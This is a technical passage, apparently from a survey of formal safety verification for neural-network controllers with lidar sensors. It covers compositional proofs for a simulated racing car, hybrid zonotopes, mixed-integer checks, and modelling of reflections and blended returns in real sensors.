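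In these states, the verifier uses the formula for a wall that the ray does not hit. This is sound because the other branch still covers the correct case, but it adds runs that cannot happen. The formula extends only slightly past the corner, so its readings are at most about 6 millimetres outside the true range for that wall. Without a split, the verifier would have to allow for every reading in the 1.9-metre gap. The error from the cut also shrinks in proportion to the slice, whereas the gap does not.

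A tool that stores flat-sided sets can follow the slant, which leaves only the error from the curve. The boundary departs from a straight line by about 0.0001 degrees over 5 millimetres and by almost 0.2 degrees over 20 centimetres. For slices as narrow as those in the racing-car study, the slant therefore matters far more than the curve.

### Whether 41 rays is still the limit

Later work made the proofs faster. *Verisig 2.0*, published by Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues in 2021, addresses the wrapping effect, the error that builds up when a tool repeatedly encloses a set in a simpler shape. For example, an upright box around a square turned by 45 degrees has twice the square's area. The paper's tool rotates the coordinates to fit the set before it bounds each layer of the network. If the error interval of a Taylor model grows too large, the tool replaces the model with a slightly larger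 one that has no error interval, because polynomial terms lose less precision in later steps.

The newer version of Verisig reduced the verification time on a 5-millimetre slice for the 21-ray car from 14.5 hours to 57 minutes. Using 40 processor cores for the network instead of one saved only 7% of the time, so the network probably accounts for little of the remaining time. The older version presumably spent most of its extra 13 hours on the network or on work caused by its looser bounds. Manganaris and colleagues also list the original Verisig among early methods that often had large over-approximation errors.

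Faster verification did not lead to tests with more rays. *Verisig 2.0* gives 41 as the largest number of measurements in earlier work, but its own tests of the car use 21. Waite and colleagues also used 21, as does *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (2025), which monitors a controller from the racing-car study while it drives instead of proving it safe in advance. The failures at 61 rays therefore reflect the original study's tool, computer and time limits, not how many rays current tools could handle.

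Another option is to give the verified part of the controller fewer rays. The indoor robot in *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* has a scanner with 1,080 rays, but its software reduces each scan to 11 readings, spread evenly over the 180 degrees in front of the robot. This leaves far fewer boundaries at which a set could split. However, the 11 rays are 18 degrees apart, so at the readings' 3-metre limit, neighbouring rays are about 0.9 metres apart.

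## Keeping the number of cases manageable

When a verifier follows each surface a ray could hit as a separate branch, the number of branches tends to grow with the length of the run. Sometimes a proof about a single step can replace a proof about the whole run. In each control period, the hovering robot moves 10 centimetres up if its height is 6 metres or less and 10 centimetres down otherwise. If it starts between 5.9 and 6.1 metres, it is still in that range one period later. Checking the two branches of this step proves that the robot stays in the range forever, because every later step starts from the same range.

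A car in a hallway rarely returns to its starting range within one step, but it can over a longer stretch of track. The verifier can then verify each stretch separately and join the proofs.

### Five segments with matching entries and exits

Ivanov, Jothimurugan and colleagues (2021), in *Compositional Learning and Verification of Neural Network Controllers*, used this idea to prove that a simulated racing car can safely drive tracks of any length. Their tracks consist of five kinds of segment: a straight, a 90-degree turn in either direction and a 120-degree turn in either direction. Each segment has an entry region and an exit region, which are boxes of positions, headings and speeds. The proof has to show that:

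- from every state in a segment's entry region, the car reaches the exit region without hitting a wall, and does not leave the segment anywhere else
- every state in the exit region lies in the entry region of whichever segment comes next.

A car that starts in an entry region therefore drives safely to the exit region. The exit region lies inside the next entry region, so the same argument applies again. Hoare logic, a standard way to prove programs correct, combines proofs about pieces of a program in the same way.

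Proving that the car drives safely through a segment takes many hours with Verisig, the tool from the original racing-car study. Checking that an exit region fits inside an entry region is much easier. Both regions are boxes and the change of coordinates between segments is affine, so checking the corners of the exit region is enough. All five segments have the same entry region when measured from their own starting lines, so five checks cover all 25 ordered pairs of segments.

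The same five proofs cover all of the nearly 10 million ways to arrange ten segments. At the exit of each segment, all the branches lie in one box, and the next proof starts from that box, so the branches don't multiply from one segment to the next. Otherwise, ten turns that each multiplied them by eight would produce more than a billion branches.

### Finding a region the car can return to

This works only if the controller brings the car back to the same narrow range after every segment. Ivanov and colleagues therefore trained it to return to the middle of the hallway after 90-degree turns, though this seemed too difficult after 120-degree turns. They then used an algorithm to find regions that suited the trained controller.

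The algorithm starts with small boxes and simulates runs from random states inside them. If a run ends outside the exit box, the algorithm enlarges that box to include the endpoint. If a car leaves one segment outside the next segment's entry box, the algorithm enlarges that entry box in the same way. It stops when the simulations show no more need to enlarge the boxes or when it reaches its round limit, and fails if a box would have to include a state from which the car crashed. The boxes are only candidates until Verisig proves them. The researchers repeated the training, search and proof three or four times, with different training rewards, before a proof succeeded.

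In the entry region they found, the car is 75 to 83 centimetres from the left wall of a 1.5-metre hallway. It points within about a quarter of a degree of straight ahead and travels at exactly 2.4 metres per second. The region extends 24 centimetres along the track because the car travels that far between scans and can be anywhere in that distance when it takes its first scan in the new segment.

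### Why the car may misjudge the segment

The car has no map, so it uses another network to predict the kind of segment from the scan. Five further networks, one for each kind, detect when the car has left that kind of segment. The prediction stays the same until the matching detector reports an exit, and then the predicting network makes a new one. The prediction selects the steering network, either the one for 90-degree turns and straights or the one for 120-degree turns. On left turns, the controller mirrors the scan and reverses the steering command.

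Some wrong guesses are unavoidable because the scan at the start of a 90-degree turn is the same as in a straight section. The study's coordinates put the turn's inner corner 5 metres beyond the starting line, which is the limit of the sensor's range.

The proof does not require the guess to be right. Verisig computes which guesses are possible for the current set of scans and follows the steering network that each one would select. The car only has to reach the exit region safely, whichever networks steer it. A wrong guess may create extra branches, and the proof fails if it leads to a crash, but it cannot make an unsafe controller pass.

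The general theorem treats the controller as a function of the current scan alone, but this controller's output also depends on its previous guess. An entry region should therefore specify which previous guesses it allows, but the published regions list only position, heading and speed. The guess at a boundary is probably "straight", because the scan there shows only hallway.

### Straights of any length

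A straight section can have any length above a minimum, so proving safety for one length is not enough. The sensor readings inside the section do not depend on how far along it the car has travelled, which makes a proof by induction possible.

The simplest induction needs a range of sideways positions and headings that the car stays in after every step, but such a range is hard to find. A car that is near the right edge of the range and points slightly to the right will leave it at once, even though the controller soon steers it back. Ivanov and colleagues instead look for a smaller range to which the car keeps returning. They prove that the car reaches this range from the entry region before the shortest possible straight ends, and that from anywhere in the range, the car moves forward and returns to the range after a fixed number of steps.

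The straight could end at any point in this cycle, so the proof must also show that the car's sideways position, heading and speed stay within the exit region's limits throughout. If they do, the car will leave through the exit region on a straight of any permitted length.

### What the proofs cost and what they cover

Ivanov and colleagues divided the entry region of each turn, an area of 10 by 25 centimetres, into 1,000 squares of 5 by 5 millimetres. They made this region slightly larger than the one found by the search to allow for approximation error.

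| Segment | Separate proofs | Average branches | Average hours per proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90-degree right turn | 1,000 | 8.2 | 5.8 |
| 90-degree left turn | 1,000 | 6.8 | 7.1 |
| 120-degree right turn | 1,000 | 12.2 | 12.2 |
| 120-degree left turn | 1,000 | 14.6 | 11.4 |
| straight, from the entry region | 20 | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| straight, repeating cycle | 1 | 1.0 | 0.04 |

The total, including the squares that took over 60 hours each, is about 36,500 processor-hours, or 19 days on the study's 80-core machine if every core stayed busy. The left turns needed separate proofs because the guessing networks are not left-right symmetric.

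Most of this work is needed because the car can travel 24 centimetres between scans. When the researchers ignored this distance, each turn needed only 20 proofs of two to three hours, and all four turns took about 208 processor-hours in total. Allowing for the distance multiplied the work by about 175.

The range sensor also adds to the computing time. The researchers trained a second controller that receives the car's exact state and the correct kind of segment. Its proof for the 90-degree right turn took less than two processor-hours, compared with 5,800 for the controller that uses the sensor, although its entry region was 30 centimetres wide. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the second controller's steering networks were also smaller.

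The proofs cover a simulated car whose error-free sensor has 21 rays spaced 11.5 degrees apart. The car counts as safe if it stays at least 15 centimetres from the walls, half the margin in the original racing-car study. The entry region found by the search includes only states in which the car is at top speed, so it does not cover a car that starts from rest. A different hallway width or turn angle, or an obstacle on the track, would need a new proof.

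Joining the proofs also requires that the scan depend only on the current segment. The 5 metres of hallway before each 90-degree turn ensure this, because a car in the previous segment is too far away to detect the corner. But they also put the inner corners of two consecutive 90-degree right turns 11.5 metres apart, so the result doesn't cover tracks whose turns are closer together.

### Keeping separate pieces in one set

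Joining proofs limits how long the branches can multiply, but the verifier still follows them one by one within each segment. A hybrid zonotope can instead hold all the pieces of a reachable set in a single formula. It contains every point x that we can write as

x = c + G_c ξ_c + G_b ξ_b

subject to the equations

A_c ξ_c + A_b ξ_b = b

Here c is the centre. Each entry of ξ_c can be any number from −1 to 1, and each entry of ξ_b must be either −1 or 1. The columns of G_c, called continuous generators, stretch the set, and the columns of G_b, called binary generators, switch between its pieces. The equations exclude some combinations of entries. With n binary generators, the set can have up to 2ⁿ convex pieces, as Zhang and Xu explain in *Reachability Analysis and Safety Verification of Neural Feedback Systems via Hybrid Zonotopes*, but the formula represents them without listing each one.

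In the 10-metre room with the square obstacle, the eastward readings near the obstacle's north edge lay between 2.8 and 3 metres or between 8.8 and 9 metres. We can write both ranges as

r = 5.9 + 0.1ξ + 3β

where ξ runs from −1 to 1 and β is −1 or 1. No reading between 3 and 8.8 metres satisfies this formula. If we allowed β to take every value from −1 to 1, we would get back the hull, from 2.8 to 9 metres.

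### The room's sensor map as a hybrid zonotope

The same kind of set can describe the sensor map for the whole room. The free floor divides into four rectangles, and the reading is an affine function of position in each. If we plot position and reading in three dimensions, each floor rectangle becomes a tilted rectangle. The one west of the obstacle, for example, has corners (p1, p2, r) at (0, 4, 4), (4, 4, 0), (4, 6, 0) and (0, 6, 4).

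Siefert, Bird and colleagues (2023), in *Reachability Analysis Using Hybrid Zonotopes and Functional Decomposition*, show how to combine any such collection of flat-sided convex pieces into one hybrid zonotope. Applied to this room, their recipe writes each point as a weighted average of corners:

(p1, p2, r) = λ₁v₁ + λ₂v₂ + … + λ₁₄v₁₄

The four tilted rectangles have 14 different corners v, because two corners are each shared by two rectangles. Each corner has a weight λ that is at least zero, and the weights add up to 1. Each rectangle has a switch that is 0 or 1, and the switches add up to 1, so exactly one rectangle is on. Only the corners of that rectangle can have positive weights.

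Rescaling the weights and switches to the range from −1 to 1 gives a hybrid zonotope with 28 continuous generators, 4 binary generators and 16 equations. Fourteen of the continuous generators represent the weights. The other 14 are slack variables, which turn the 14 limits on the weights into equations.

This set allows both readings at positions exactly on a jump line, although the true reading there is the shorter one. Including the longer reading is sound and adds only one reading at each of those positions.

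We can build one map per ray and require all the maps to use the same position. The numbers of binary generators are then added across rays instead of multiplied. In the 12-corner workspace of Sun and colleagues, each ray needs about 13 convex pieces, so 38 rays need about 500 binary generators, compared with 2,418 floor regions.

### Passing the set through the network and the dynamics

A ReLU network fits the same form. The graph of one ReLU consists of two straight segments, so one binary generator can choose between them. *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Systems Using Hybrid Zonotopes* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2023) describes the network exactly, using four continuous generators, one binary generator and three equations per neuron. A network with 15 neurons therefore needs 15 binary generators, whereas Zhang and Xu's earlier method could need about 33,000.

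With affine dynamics, x′ = Ax + Bu, computing the next set only requires multiplying the centre and generators by fixed matrices. The position and the command depend on the same ξ and β, so each command stays matched to its position.

The hovering robot shows how the set grows. We can write a starting height between 5.9 and 6.1 metres as

6 + 0.05ξ + 0.05β

where β is 1 above the edge and −1 below it. The robot moves by −0.1β, so its next height is

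6 + 0.05ξ − 0.05β

At the next scan, a new pair ξ′ and β′ records which side of the edge the robot is on. Both expressions must give the same height, so

ξ − β = ξ′ + β′

Each scan adds one binary generator and one equation. A run of 70 scans therefore has 70 binary generators, whereas case splitting could produce 2⁷⁰ branches. The equations rule out most combinations, because a robot that was above the edge at one scan can be above it at the next only if its height is exactly 6.

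Siefert and colleagues build one set that contains every possible pair of a state and its next state. To compute the next reachable set, they select the pairs whose first state lies in the current reachable set and keep the second states. The size of the reachable set's description therefore grows by a fixed amount per step.

### Checking safety with a mixed-integer program

To verify safety, the verifier checks whether the reachable set and the unsafe set share a state. If both are hybrid zonotopes, a shared state must satisfy the equations of both sets. Zhang and colleagues search for one with a mixed-integer linear program, in which some unknowns are continuous and others must take one of two values. The program minimizes the largest continuous entry over all choices of the binary entries. Since continuous entries cannot exceed 1, a minimum above 1 proves that the sets do not meet. If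 the minimum is 1 or less and every set is exact, the solution gives a state in the model that is both reachable and unsafe.

The solver now has to search through the cases. It typically starts by letting the binary entries vary continuously between −1 and 1, which makes the problem easy. If the sets cannot meet even in this relaxed problem, they cannot meet for any combination of binary values, and the search ends. Otherwise, the solver fixes one binary entry at −1 and then at 1, and repeats the test for each. It can therefore avoid checking every combination separately, but in the worst case the time still grows exponentially with the number of binary generators.

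### The sizes handled so far

The largest tests in this literature differ in what they prove:

- Zhang and colleagues worked backwards from the unsafe states for five steps, with a network of 15 neurons. A model with one position and one velocity led to 85 binary generators, and a ground robot moving in a plane led to 95. Each safety check took less than a second. On the smaller model, two methods that use convex approximations raised a false alarm.
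- Chung and Kousik (2025), in *Provably-Safe Neural Network Training Using Hybrid Zonotope Reachability Analysis*, checked the outputs of networks with up to 240 neurons. The check took 0.3 seconds with one hidden layer and 1.4 seconds with the same neurons in three layers. These checks cover a single pass through the network, not a run of the closed loop.
- Siefert and colleagues analysed VerticalCAS, the aircraft advisory system whose output changes abruptly when two advisories tie. Their closed-loop set had 842 binary generators and took 2.8 seconds to build. They then found a violation of the safety requirement in 0.8 seconds.

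VerticalCAS shows that the method can handle a command that jumps, but finding one violation can be much easier than proving that none exists.

In another test, Siefert and colleagues bounded the states that a pendulum with a 50-neuron controller could reach over 20 steps. From a small starting set, their method took 312 seconds, while three of the four competing tools took less than one second. From a much larger starting set, it took 40 minutes but was the only method whose error did not diverge. The other tools could have split the larger set, and one succeeded after splitting it into 160 parts. Replacing the sets with simpler ones every three steps took up more than 96% of the time. This kept the number of generators down but made the result approximate.

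None of these papers applies hybrid zonotopes to a range sensor. The robot studied by Sun and colleagues would be a natural first case, since its fixed heading, linear dynamics and ReLU network all fit the hybrid zonotope form exactly.

The racing car would be much harder, because its readings involve division by a cosine. Siefert and colleagues handle such formulas by breaking them into functions of one variable and approximating each with straight pieces and an error bound. For example, they rewrite a product xy as ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4, which needs only squares. The reading d/cos φ would need three such functions: 1/cos φ and two squares. With ten pieces for each function, 21 rays would add at least 630 binary generators per scan, or about 44,000 over a seven-second run.

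### Moving all the fragments together

A verifier can also keep the pieces as an explicit list and move the whole list forward one step at a time. *Certified Set Convergence for Piecewise Affine Systems* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) does this for systems whose state space is divided into regions, each with its own affine equation. A robot with a fixed heading, linear dynamics, a ReLU network and a range sensor is such a system. Each region is the part of a cell where a particular set of ReLUs is on.

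Their study, however, concerns groups of objects that all receive the same commands, fixed in advance, such as a swarm of magnetic microrobots in one magnetic field. The task is to bring every object to a target despite small disturbances, and it involves no sensor or neural network.

At each step, the verifier cuts every fragment along the boundaries between regions. It moves each part by the equation of its own region, adds the possible disturbances and puts the results in a new list. The fragments are constrained zonotopes, which are hybrid zonotopes without binary generators. They can represent any bounded convex set with flat sides, so the cuts are exact even along slanted boundaries. The verifier applies the equations of both regions to a state on a boundary, so the method is sound whichever equation holds there. The proof succeeds if all fragments lie in the target at the same step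 and none has left the permitted area before then.

Huang and colleagues tested an artificial system with eight regions, the swarm, and parts sliding on a tilting tray. For each system, they divided the possible starting positions into cells and verified every cell. The artificial system had 1,296 cells, and a successful check took a median of 3.2 seconds. The swarm had 120 cells and a median of 9.0 seconds, and the tray had 720 cells and a median of 53.6 seconds. The reachable sets did split during these checks. Each starting set for the swarm was at least 0.7 millimetres wide, but the swarm moves at most 0.31 millimetres towards the first boundary in a step, so the set had to lie across that boundary at some point.

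Exact cuts made a modest difference. Replacing each part with its bounding box made the proven arrival time at the target later in 971 of the 2,136 cells and made the proof fail in 10.

Keeping a list of convex fragments makes each check simpler, because the verifier can test one fragment against the ellipsoidal target without any binary choices. The same test on a single hybrid zonotope would need a mixed-integer program. But the list can grow at every boundary, so the verifier merges fragments when there are more than 300. The merged set contains all the original fragments, so the proof remains sound but may become less precise.

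### Where the work goes

Joined proofs shift much of the work to the design, because someone has to choose the segments and the controller has to return to the entry region after each one. Proving each segment safe can still take a great deal of computation, but once that is done, a longer track made of the same segments needs no further proof.

Hybrid zonotopes take little time to build. Siefert and colleagues spent only 8 seconds of the 40-minute pendulum run constructing and stepping the sets. The slow steps are simplifying a set and checking whether it contains an unsafe state. With a list of fragments, each check is easy, but the verifier has to run one for every fragment. Merging fragments saves time but loses precision.

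These methods could work together, because joining proofs shortens the runs the other methods have to handle. The racing car's runs would still be long. Each 90-degree turn segment takes about 13 metres of driving, or more than 50 scans, while the exact hybrid-zonotope proofs of Zhang and colleagues cover five steps.

Chung and Kousik combined the two ideas in the simplest case, a proof one step long. They trained a three-neuron controller until a mixed-integer program confirmed that every state in a non-convex safe region leads to a state in the same region. The system therefore stays safe indefinitely. Training and checking took less than 13 seconds. The system had one position and one velocity, and the controller received exact values for both.

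## Missing and blended returns on real sensors

Proofs for range sensors usually assume that each ray reports the distance to the first surface it meets. Real sensors sometimes report a much larger distance, or a distance at which there is no surface, so their readings can jump where the floor plan shows only a flat wall.

### Reflective surfaces and glass

Plaster and wood scatter laser light in many directions, so some of it returns to the sensor even when the ray strikes at a slant. Mirrors and polished metal reflect most of the light in a single direction. Suppose the west face of the obstacle in the 10-metre room is a mirror, and a robot at (3, 4.5) has a ray pointing north-east. The ray hits the mirror after 1.4 metres and reflects to the room's west wall. The light returns along the same path, so the sensor measures 7.1 metres. That reading puts a surface at (8, 9.5), on the far side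 of the obstacle. With a 5-metre range limit, the reading is 5 metres, the same as for open space.

A metal panel set into a plaster wall can have the same effect. The reading jumps as the ray moves from the plaster onto the metal, and the jump lines run backwards from the panel's edges, as they do from an obstacle's corners.

Whether a lidar detects glass also depends on the beam's angle. According to *Detection and Utilization of Reflections in LiDAR Scans Through Plane Optimization* (2024), the light returning from a pane is strongest when the beam is perpendicular to it and weakens rapidly as the beam tilts. A robot driving past a glass door may therefore detect it only briefly. The reading jumps when the returning light becomes too weak, even though the beam is still hitting the same pane.

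The robot's state does not always determine the reading. Rife and Li (2026), in *Characterizing Lidar Range-Measurement Ambiguity due to Multiple Returns*, examined 30 successive readings along one ray from a nearly motionless sensor to a window. Three seem to have come from the glass, about 11.2 metres away, and the rest from the room behind it. A sensor map h that gives one scan for each state cannot describe such a ray, so a sound model must allow several readings for the same state.

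Glass can also be missing from the map that a verifier uses to compute h. *GlassGuard* (Guo, Lin et al., 2026) combines camera images with laser readings to add the missing panes. Its panoramic version recovered 85% of the glass in nine building-scale scenes. A verifier using that map would still treat the other 15% as open space.

### Beams that hit two surfaces

A laser beam widens with distance. *SurfFill* (2025) cites a common scanner whose beam makes a 40 by 25 millimetre spot at 10 metres. At an obstacle's edge, part of the spot can land on the obstacle and the rest on whatever is behind it.

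When a beam falls partly on an obstacle's edge and partly on a surface behind it, the sensor receives two reflected pulses. *MFCalib* (2024) explains that if the surfaces are close together, the pulses merge and the sensor reports a distance somewhere between those of the two surfaces. If the obstacle is highly reflective, its pulse can dominate even after the centre of the beam has passed the edge, so the obstacle appears slightly too wide. The sensor may also report either surface at random. In Rife and Li's scans from a parked van, readings along a single ray through a tree differed by up to 2 metres, and some rays sometimes returned nothing. In their other recording, readings along a ray to a plain wall had a standard deviation of only 2 centimetres.

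Engineers call a reading between the two surfaces a mixed pixel. In *Range Information Characterization of the Hokuyo UST-20LX LIDAR Sensor*, Cooper, Raquet and Patton (2018) found that mixed pixels were the main source of error in a small indoor scanner that produces scans in the same format as the racing car's. The scanner's beam spreads by 3 milliradians, or about 9 millimetres at 3 metres.

Ongan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had to model this effect in detail in *Learning Agile Perceptive Traversal of Sparse 3D Structures for Humanoids*. They trained a humanoid robot to jump up to monkey bars, swing along them and jump down, using a laser scanner on its head. The bars are only 2 to 6 centimetres thick, and each beam spreads in a 0.625-degree cone, which is 1.6 centimetres wide at 1.5 metres, the limit they set on the readings.

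Their training simulator treats a ray as an edge ray if its reading differs by more than 10 centimetres from that of any of its four neighbours. It deletes the reading of an edge ray with probability 5%. With probability 20%, it replaces the reading r with

r′ = (1 − t) r + t r_b

where r_b is the farthest neighbouring reading and t is a random number between 0 and 0.7. A second simulator, which they used to check the trained controller, casts 16 thin rays inside each cone. It averages their distances with weights of 1/r², so that nearer surfaces count for more, and it deletes up to half of the readings at large depth changes. On the real robot, the controller completed the whole sequence in 14 of 15 trials.

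At the obstacle's north edge in the example room, the eastward reading jumps from 3 to 9 metres. The training formula can turn the shorter reading into anything up to 7.2 metres, and the averaging formula gives 3.6 metres when half of the thin rays hit each surface. A sensor model that allows only 3 and 9 metres excludes these readings, so it is not sound for real hardware.

### Adding blended readings to a proof

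A verifier can cover blended readings with a third branch, in which the reading may be anything between the near and far distances. This is the same hull that made the earlier bounds loose, but here it applies only where the beam straddles the edge. For a 3-milliradian beam and a corner 3 metres away, that is a strip about 9 millimetres wide.

For the hovering robot, the strip runs from about 5.9955 to 6.0045 metres. Inside it, the robot may move 10 centimetres either up or down, so the proven range grows by only 4.5 millimetres at each end. The robot still stays in that range forever.

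A neural network may react less predictably. In an earlier example, a network responded to a reading of 6 metres with a speed of 3 metres per second. This was a false alarm because an ideal sensor never gives that reading, but a sensor that blends returns can produce it. The robot could then move 30 centimetres in one control period.

Blended readings are rarer when the controller uses fewer rays. A 3-milliradian beam covers 0.17 degrees. If the rays are 11.5 degrees apart, as in the 21-ray racing car, a given corner lies inside one of the beams in about 1.5% of scans. With a ray every quarter of a degree, the figure is about 69%.

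### Twelve controllers in a real hallway

Ivanov and colleagues tested their twelve 21-ray controllers in a real hallway with the same dimensions as their model. Each controller drove ten runs of seven seconds with most of the reflective surfaces covered and ten with them uncovered. A run counted as safe if the car did not hit a wall, a weaker requirement than the 30-centimetre margin in the proofs.

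The table separates the seven controllers that Verisig had verified when the researchers first published these tests from the five it had not:

| Training | Verified? | Controllers | Safe runs, surfaces covered | Safe runs, surfaces uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG | yes | 2 | 18 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| DDPG | no | 4 | 36 of 40 | 20 of 40 |
| DDPG | total | 6 | 54 of 60 | 22 of 60 |
| TD3 | yes | 5 | 46 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
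| TD3 | no | 1 | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| TD3 | total | 6 | 55 of 60 | 54 of 60 |

With the surfaces covered, about nine runs in ten were safe whichever algorithm had trained the controller. The researchers attribute the remaining crashes to sensor faults they could not completely eliminate. Uncovering the surfaces hardly affected the TD3 controllers but caused the DDPG controllers to crash in most runs.

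Ivanov and colleagues conclude that verification is strongly correlated with safe driving when the surfaces are covered. The counts don't support this, because the verified controllers were safe in 64 of 70 runs (91%) and the others in 45 of 50 (90%). With the surfaces uncovered, the verified controllers did somewhat better overall, with 47 safe runs of 70 (67%) against 29 of 50 (58%). But this is because most of them were trained with TD3. Among the DDPG controllers, the verified ones did much worse. One was safe in none of its ten uncovered runs and the other in only two. (Verisig later verified three more of the twelve, which leaves too few unverified controllers for a useful comparison.)

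These crashes don't contradict the proofs, which cover only scans without reflections. To test whether missing rays could explain the crashes, the researchers removed five random rays around the turn in simulation. The DDPG controller that had no safe real runs with the reflective surfaces uncovered was safe in 24% of simulated runs, and one that had four was safe in 51%. Two TD3 controllers that had nine each were safe in 75% and 83%. The controllers ranked in the same order as in the real tests. The researchers could not train a controller that handled missing rays reliably.

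It also matters which rays fail. *Risk Verification of Stochastic Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2022) compares three simulated sensors for the same car. The first adds only slight noise to the correct distances, the second also drops five random rays for the whole run, and the third is a generative adversarial network (GAN) trained to imitate the real hallway scans. The paper compares the steering commands that six new controllers gave on each sensor's simulated scans with those they gave on real scans. Dropping random rays brought the commands no closer to the real ones overall, but the GAN brought them much closer for every controller.

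Good performance on clean scans was a poor predictor of performance with faults. The best of the six controllers on clean scans was the worst on the GAN's scans, judged by the margin that the car kept in nine runs out of ten.

### Why a continuous network cannot reproduce a jump

Waite and colleagues argue that a GAN, though it may be useful for simulation, is a poor model of reflected rays for a proof. A standard neural network is a continuous function. Suppose a ray reads 1 metre when it hits a plaster wall and 5 metres when it hits a metal panel. As the car moves across the boundary, the network's output must pass through every value between 1 and 5 metres, although the reflection itself produces none of them. A steeper slope shortens this transition but cannot remove it.

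A GAN also takes random numbers as input, so it can produce different scans for the same state, but this does not avoid the problem. Suppose a ray should read 1 metre half the time and 5 metres the other half, and the network computes the reading from one normally distributed number z. If the reading changes by at most L metres per unit of z, it takes false values between 1 and 5 metres over an interval of z at least 4/L long. This interval lies around z = 0, where the density is highest, so its probability is at least about 1.6/L. To keep the false readings below 1%, L must be at least about 160.

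In *Can Push-forward Generative Models Fit Multimodal Distributions?*, Salmona, Desolneux and colleagues (2022) prove a general lower bound on the difference between the generated and real distributions. The bound depends on the distance between the clusters of real values and on the network's Lipschitz constant (L in the example). Engineers often limit this constant to stabilize training, so they have to trade stability against accuracy. *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* (2026) likewise finds that, among networks that generate robot actions, smoother ones can represent fewer well-separated clusters.

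In the experiments of Salmona and colleagues, diffusion models, which build their output over many small steps, did not have this limitation. That helps in simulation, where a false reading does little harm if it is rare enough. But a sound verifier must cover every value of the random input, however unlikely. If each step of a diffusion model is continuous, the whole model is too, so the verifier still has to include every reading between 1 and 5 metres.

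### A classifier for failed rays and a network that repairs scans

Waite and colleagues avoid the false readings by training a network to predict which rays fail. The network takes the car's position, its heading and the clean scan from the wall model, and gives each ray a score. If the score is above a threshold, the model replaces the ray's clean reading with the 5-metre maximum; otherwise, it keeps the clean reading. The score is continuous, but the modelled reading can jump when the score crosses the threshold.

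The training data came from 115 of the real hallway runs. The recordings contained scans but no positions, so the researchers estimated the positions with a particle filter, which tracks many possible positions and gives more weight to those whose predicted scans match the real ones. They labelled a ray as failed if its real reading differed from the clean model by more than a set amount. This labelling cannot represent blended returns. A ray that reads 3 metres where the model predicts 1.25 may count as failed, and the noise model then uses 5 metres instead of 3.

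Because the original controllers often crashed when rays failed, the researchers also trained a denoiser, a small network that tries to turn a faulty scan back into the clean one. In the proof, the loop runs as follows:

1. The wall model computes the clean scan for the car's position and heading.
2. The classifier picks the rays that fail, and the model sets them to 5 metres.
3. The denoiser repairs the scan.
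4. The original controller computes a steering angle from the repaired scan.
5. The car moves for a tenth of a second.

A real car would run only the denoiser and the controller, since the building itself would cause the faults. The proof only has to show that steering from the denoised scans keeps the car safe, so the denoiser doesn't have to restore every scan correctly.

For the proof, Waite and colleagues chose a TD3 controller that had been safe in nine of its ten uncovered runs. They proved that the car gets safely round the first right turn from anywhere in a 20-centimetre range across the hallway, if it starts 9 metres from the wall ahead and points exactly along the hallway. They started with 8,000 intervals and divided any that took more than 24 hours, which brought the total to 8,236.

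The average number of branches rose to 6.9, from 2.8 for the same controller with the clean sensor, partly because of uncertain answers from the classifier. It rose even though the starting intervals were only 1/200 as wide. The networks took 42% of the verification time, up from roughly 10%, because the loop now contained three of them.

### How well the noise model matched reality

The researchers trained classifiers of five sizes. The smallest labelled all 21 rays correctly in 61% of the real scans, and the largest in 100%. For the proof, they used the middle-sized classifier, which labelled all the rays correctly in 87%. When they compared the controllers' steering on modelled and real scans, the difference was small on average but sometimes reached the full range of 30 degrees.

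These figures measure only how well each classifier fits the scans it was trained on. Waite and colleagues had so few runs that they used them all for training and kept none for testing. As a partial substitute, they simulated all twelve controllers with the noise model but without the denoiser, and compared the share of safe runs with the share in the real tests.

The classifier used in the proof predicted that the six TD3 controllers would be safe in an average of 90% of runs, which matched the result in the real hallway. For the six DDPG controllers, it predicted 54%, but the real figure was 37%. Its largest error was for a DDPG controller that was safe in four of its ten real runs, where the classifier had predicted 88%. Chance alone is unlikely to explain this error, because a controller that was really safe 88% of the time would have less than a one in a thousand chance of four or fewer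 safe runs out of ten.

Larger classifiers did not predict crashes better. For all five sizes, the predictions differed from the real results by an average of 14 to 16 percentage points per controller. Part of this difference comes from having only ten real runs per controller. The rest could come from errors in the estimated positions, from the model of the car's motion, or from faults in places that the recorded runs never reached.

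### What the proof says about the actual building

The proof shows that the car is safe if rays fail exactly where the classifier predicts. It applies to a real run if the car moves as modelled and every real scan matches the modelled one. The classifier got at least one ray wrong in 13% of its training scans. At that rate, it would get about nine scans wrong in a 70-scan run. The proof does not cover such a run, though the car may still be safe.

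The classifier also gives the same answer every time the car is in a given state, but a real ray may sometimes return from a window and sometimes pass through it. The faults can also change when someone opens a door or moves a metal cabinet. After learning to fill in false gaps in one hallway, the denoiser might fill in a real opening in another.

A more cautious model would allow any set of up to five of the 21 rays to fail at each scan. A proof based on this model would hold whenever no more than five rays fail at once, as long as failed rays read 5 metres and the other readings are accurate. But the proof would have to cover 27,896 possible sets of failed rays, and the set could change at every scan. The system may also be unsafe under those conditions, which would make a proof impossible. The two TD3 controllers that Ivanov and colleagues simulated with five missing rays crashed in 17%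 and 25% of runs, although they had no denoiser.

The proof by Waite and colleagues therefore covers faults like those recorded in one hallway, which the earlier proofs left out. It does not show that the car would be safe in that hallway, and the researchers left testing the real car to future work. Waite and Ivanov later co-wrote *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, which questions whether generative models are valid substitutes for the real environment and uses statistical error bounds instead.

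## Bounding sensor error from data when no exact model exists

A verifier doesn't need a model of the scan if the controller uses the scan only to estimate a few quantities, such as the car's distance from the middle of the hallway. An estimator, usually a neural network, computes these quantities from the readings, and a separate controller π turns them into a command:

y = g(x) + v and u = π(y)

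Here g(x) is the true value of the quantity in state x, y is the estimate and v is the error. Given a bound on v, a verifier can prove that the controller is safe for every error within the bound, without modeling which wall each ray hits. A ray that narrowly misses a corner or reflects off a metal panel affects the proof only through v.

### Why one bound for every state is too wide

Estimates are often worst in a few places, such as near a corner where readings jump. Suppose a car drives along a 1.5-metre-wide hallway and must stay 30 centimetres from the walls, so its distance q from the middle may not exceed 45 centimetres. After each scan, the controller removes half of the estimated distance:

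q′ = q − (q + v)/2 = q/2 − v/2

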